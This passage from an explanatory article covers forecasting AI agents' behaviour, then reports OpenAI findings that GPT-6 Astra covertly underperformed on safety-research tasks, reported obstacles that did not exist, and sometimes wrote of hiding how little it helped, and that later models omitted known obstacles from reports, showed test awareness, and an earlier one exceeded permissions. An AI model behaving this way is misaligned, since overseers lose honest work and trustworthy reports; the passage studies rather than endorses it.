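Neighbours took similar actions as well as performing equally well. On one ALFWorld task, four of the five nearest neighbours of Google's Gemma 4 31B took the same short route it did. Three of the five models closest to it in size took longer routes, though all of them completed the task.

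The software around a model also affects its behaviour, which is part of what worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. Fujikawa and colleagues found that some of these effects roughly add up. For example, if a model is given a way to search its past steps and is also made to write out its reasoning, its position on the map shifts by about the sum of the shifts each change causes alone. Adding the shifts worked well for customer service tasks but less well for ALFWorld. The method forecasts a position on the map, not what the agent will do.

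The method also needs existing results from many models, and it works only if researchers can see the probabilities a model gives to actions someone else chose. Companies that offer their models only over the internet often don't provide these. Beyond a model's nearest thirty or so neighbours on the map, other models behave no more like it than average, so the map can't show how differently two distant models will act.

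### From one version to the next

For those models, a forecaster may have to rely on how the previous version behaved. In one test, a forecast for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra based on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been far too pessimistic. OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

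In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour had changed for the worse. When it helped with safety research, it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI published its findings on 4 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, and the Chinese news site IT之家 summarises them more fully in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

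OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capability versions. Sol had shown essentially no gap, so testing Sol would have given no warning of the gap in Astra.

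The model's written reasoning gave some clue to when it would underperform. IT之家 reports that the gap shrank from 6 points to 5 when OpenAI left out attempts in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when it also left out those in which Astra wrote that it meant to hide how little it was helping. Leaving out every attempt in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced the gap to 0.75 points. Expressed doubt therefore helps predict underperformance, though it may not cause it.

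Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

OpenAI could say when the behaviour arose but not exactly why. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. One of the automatic graders at that stage sometimes favoured quiet underperformance over either refusing or doing the work, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause. Before it had an explanation, OpenAI found that it could remove the gap by subtracting from the finished model the changes that one set of training data had produced. Further experiments did not show that those data alone were responsible.

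OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both models as similar to their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But both models were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its similar scores may not carry over to ordinary use.
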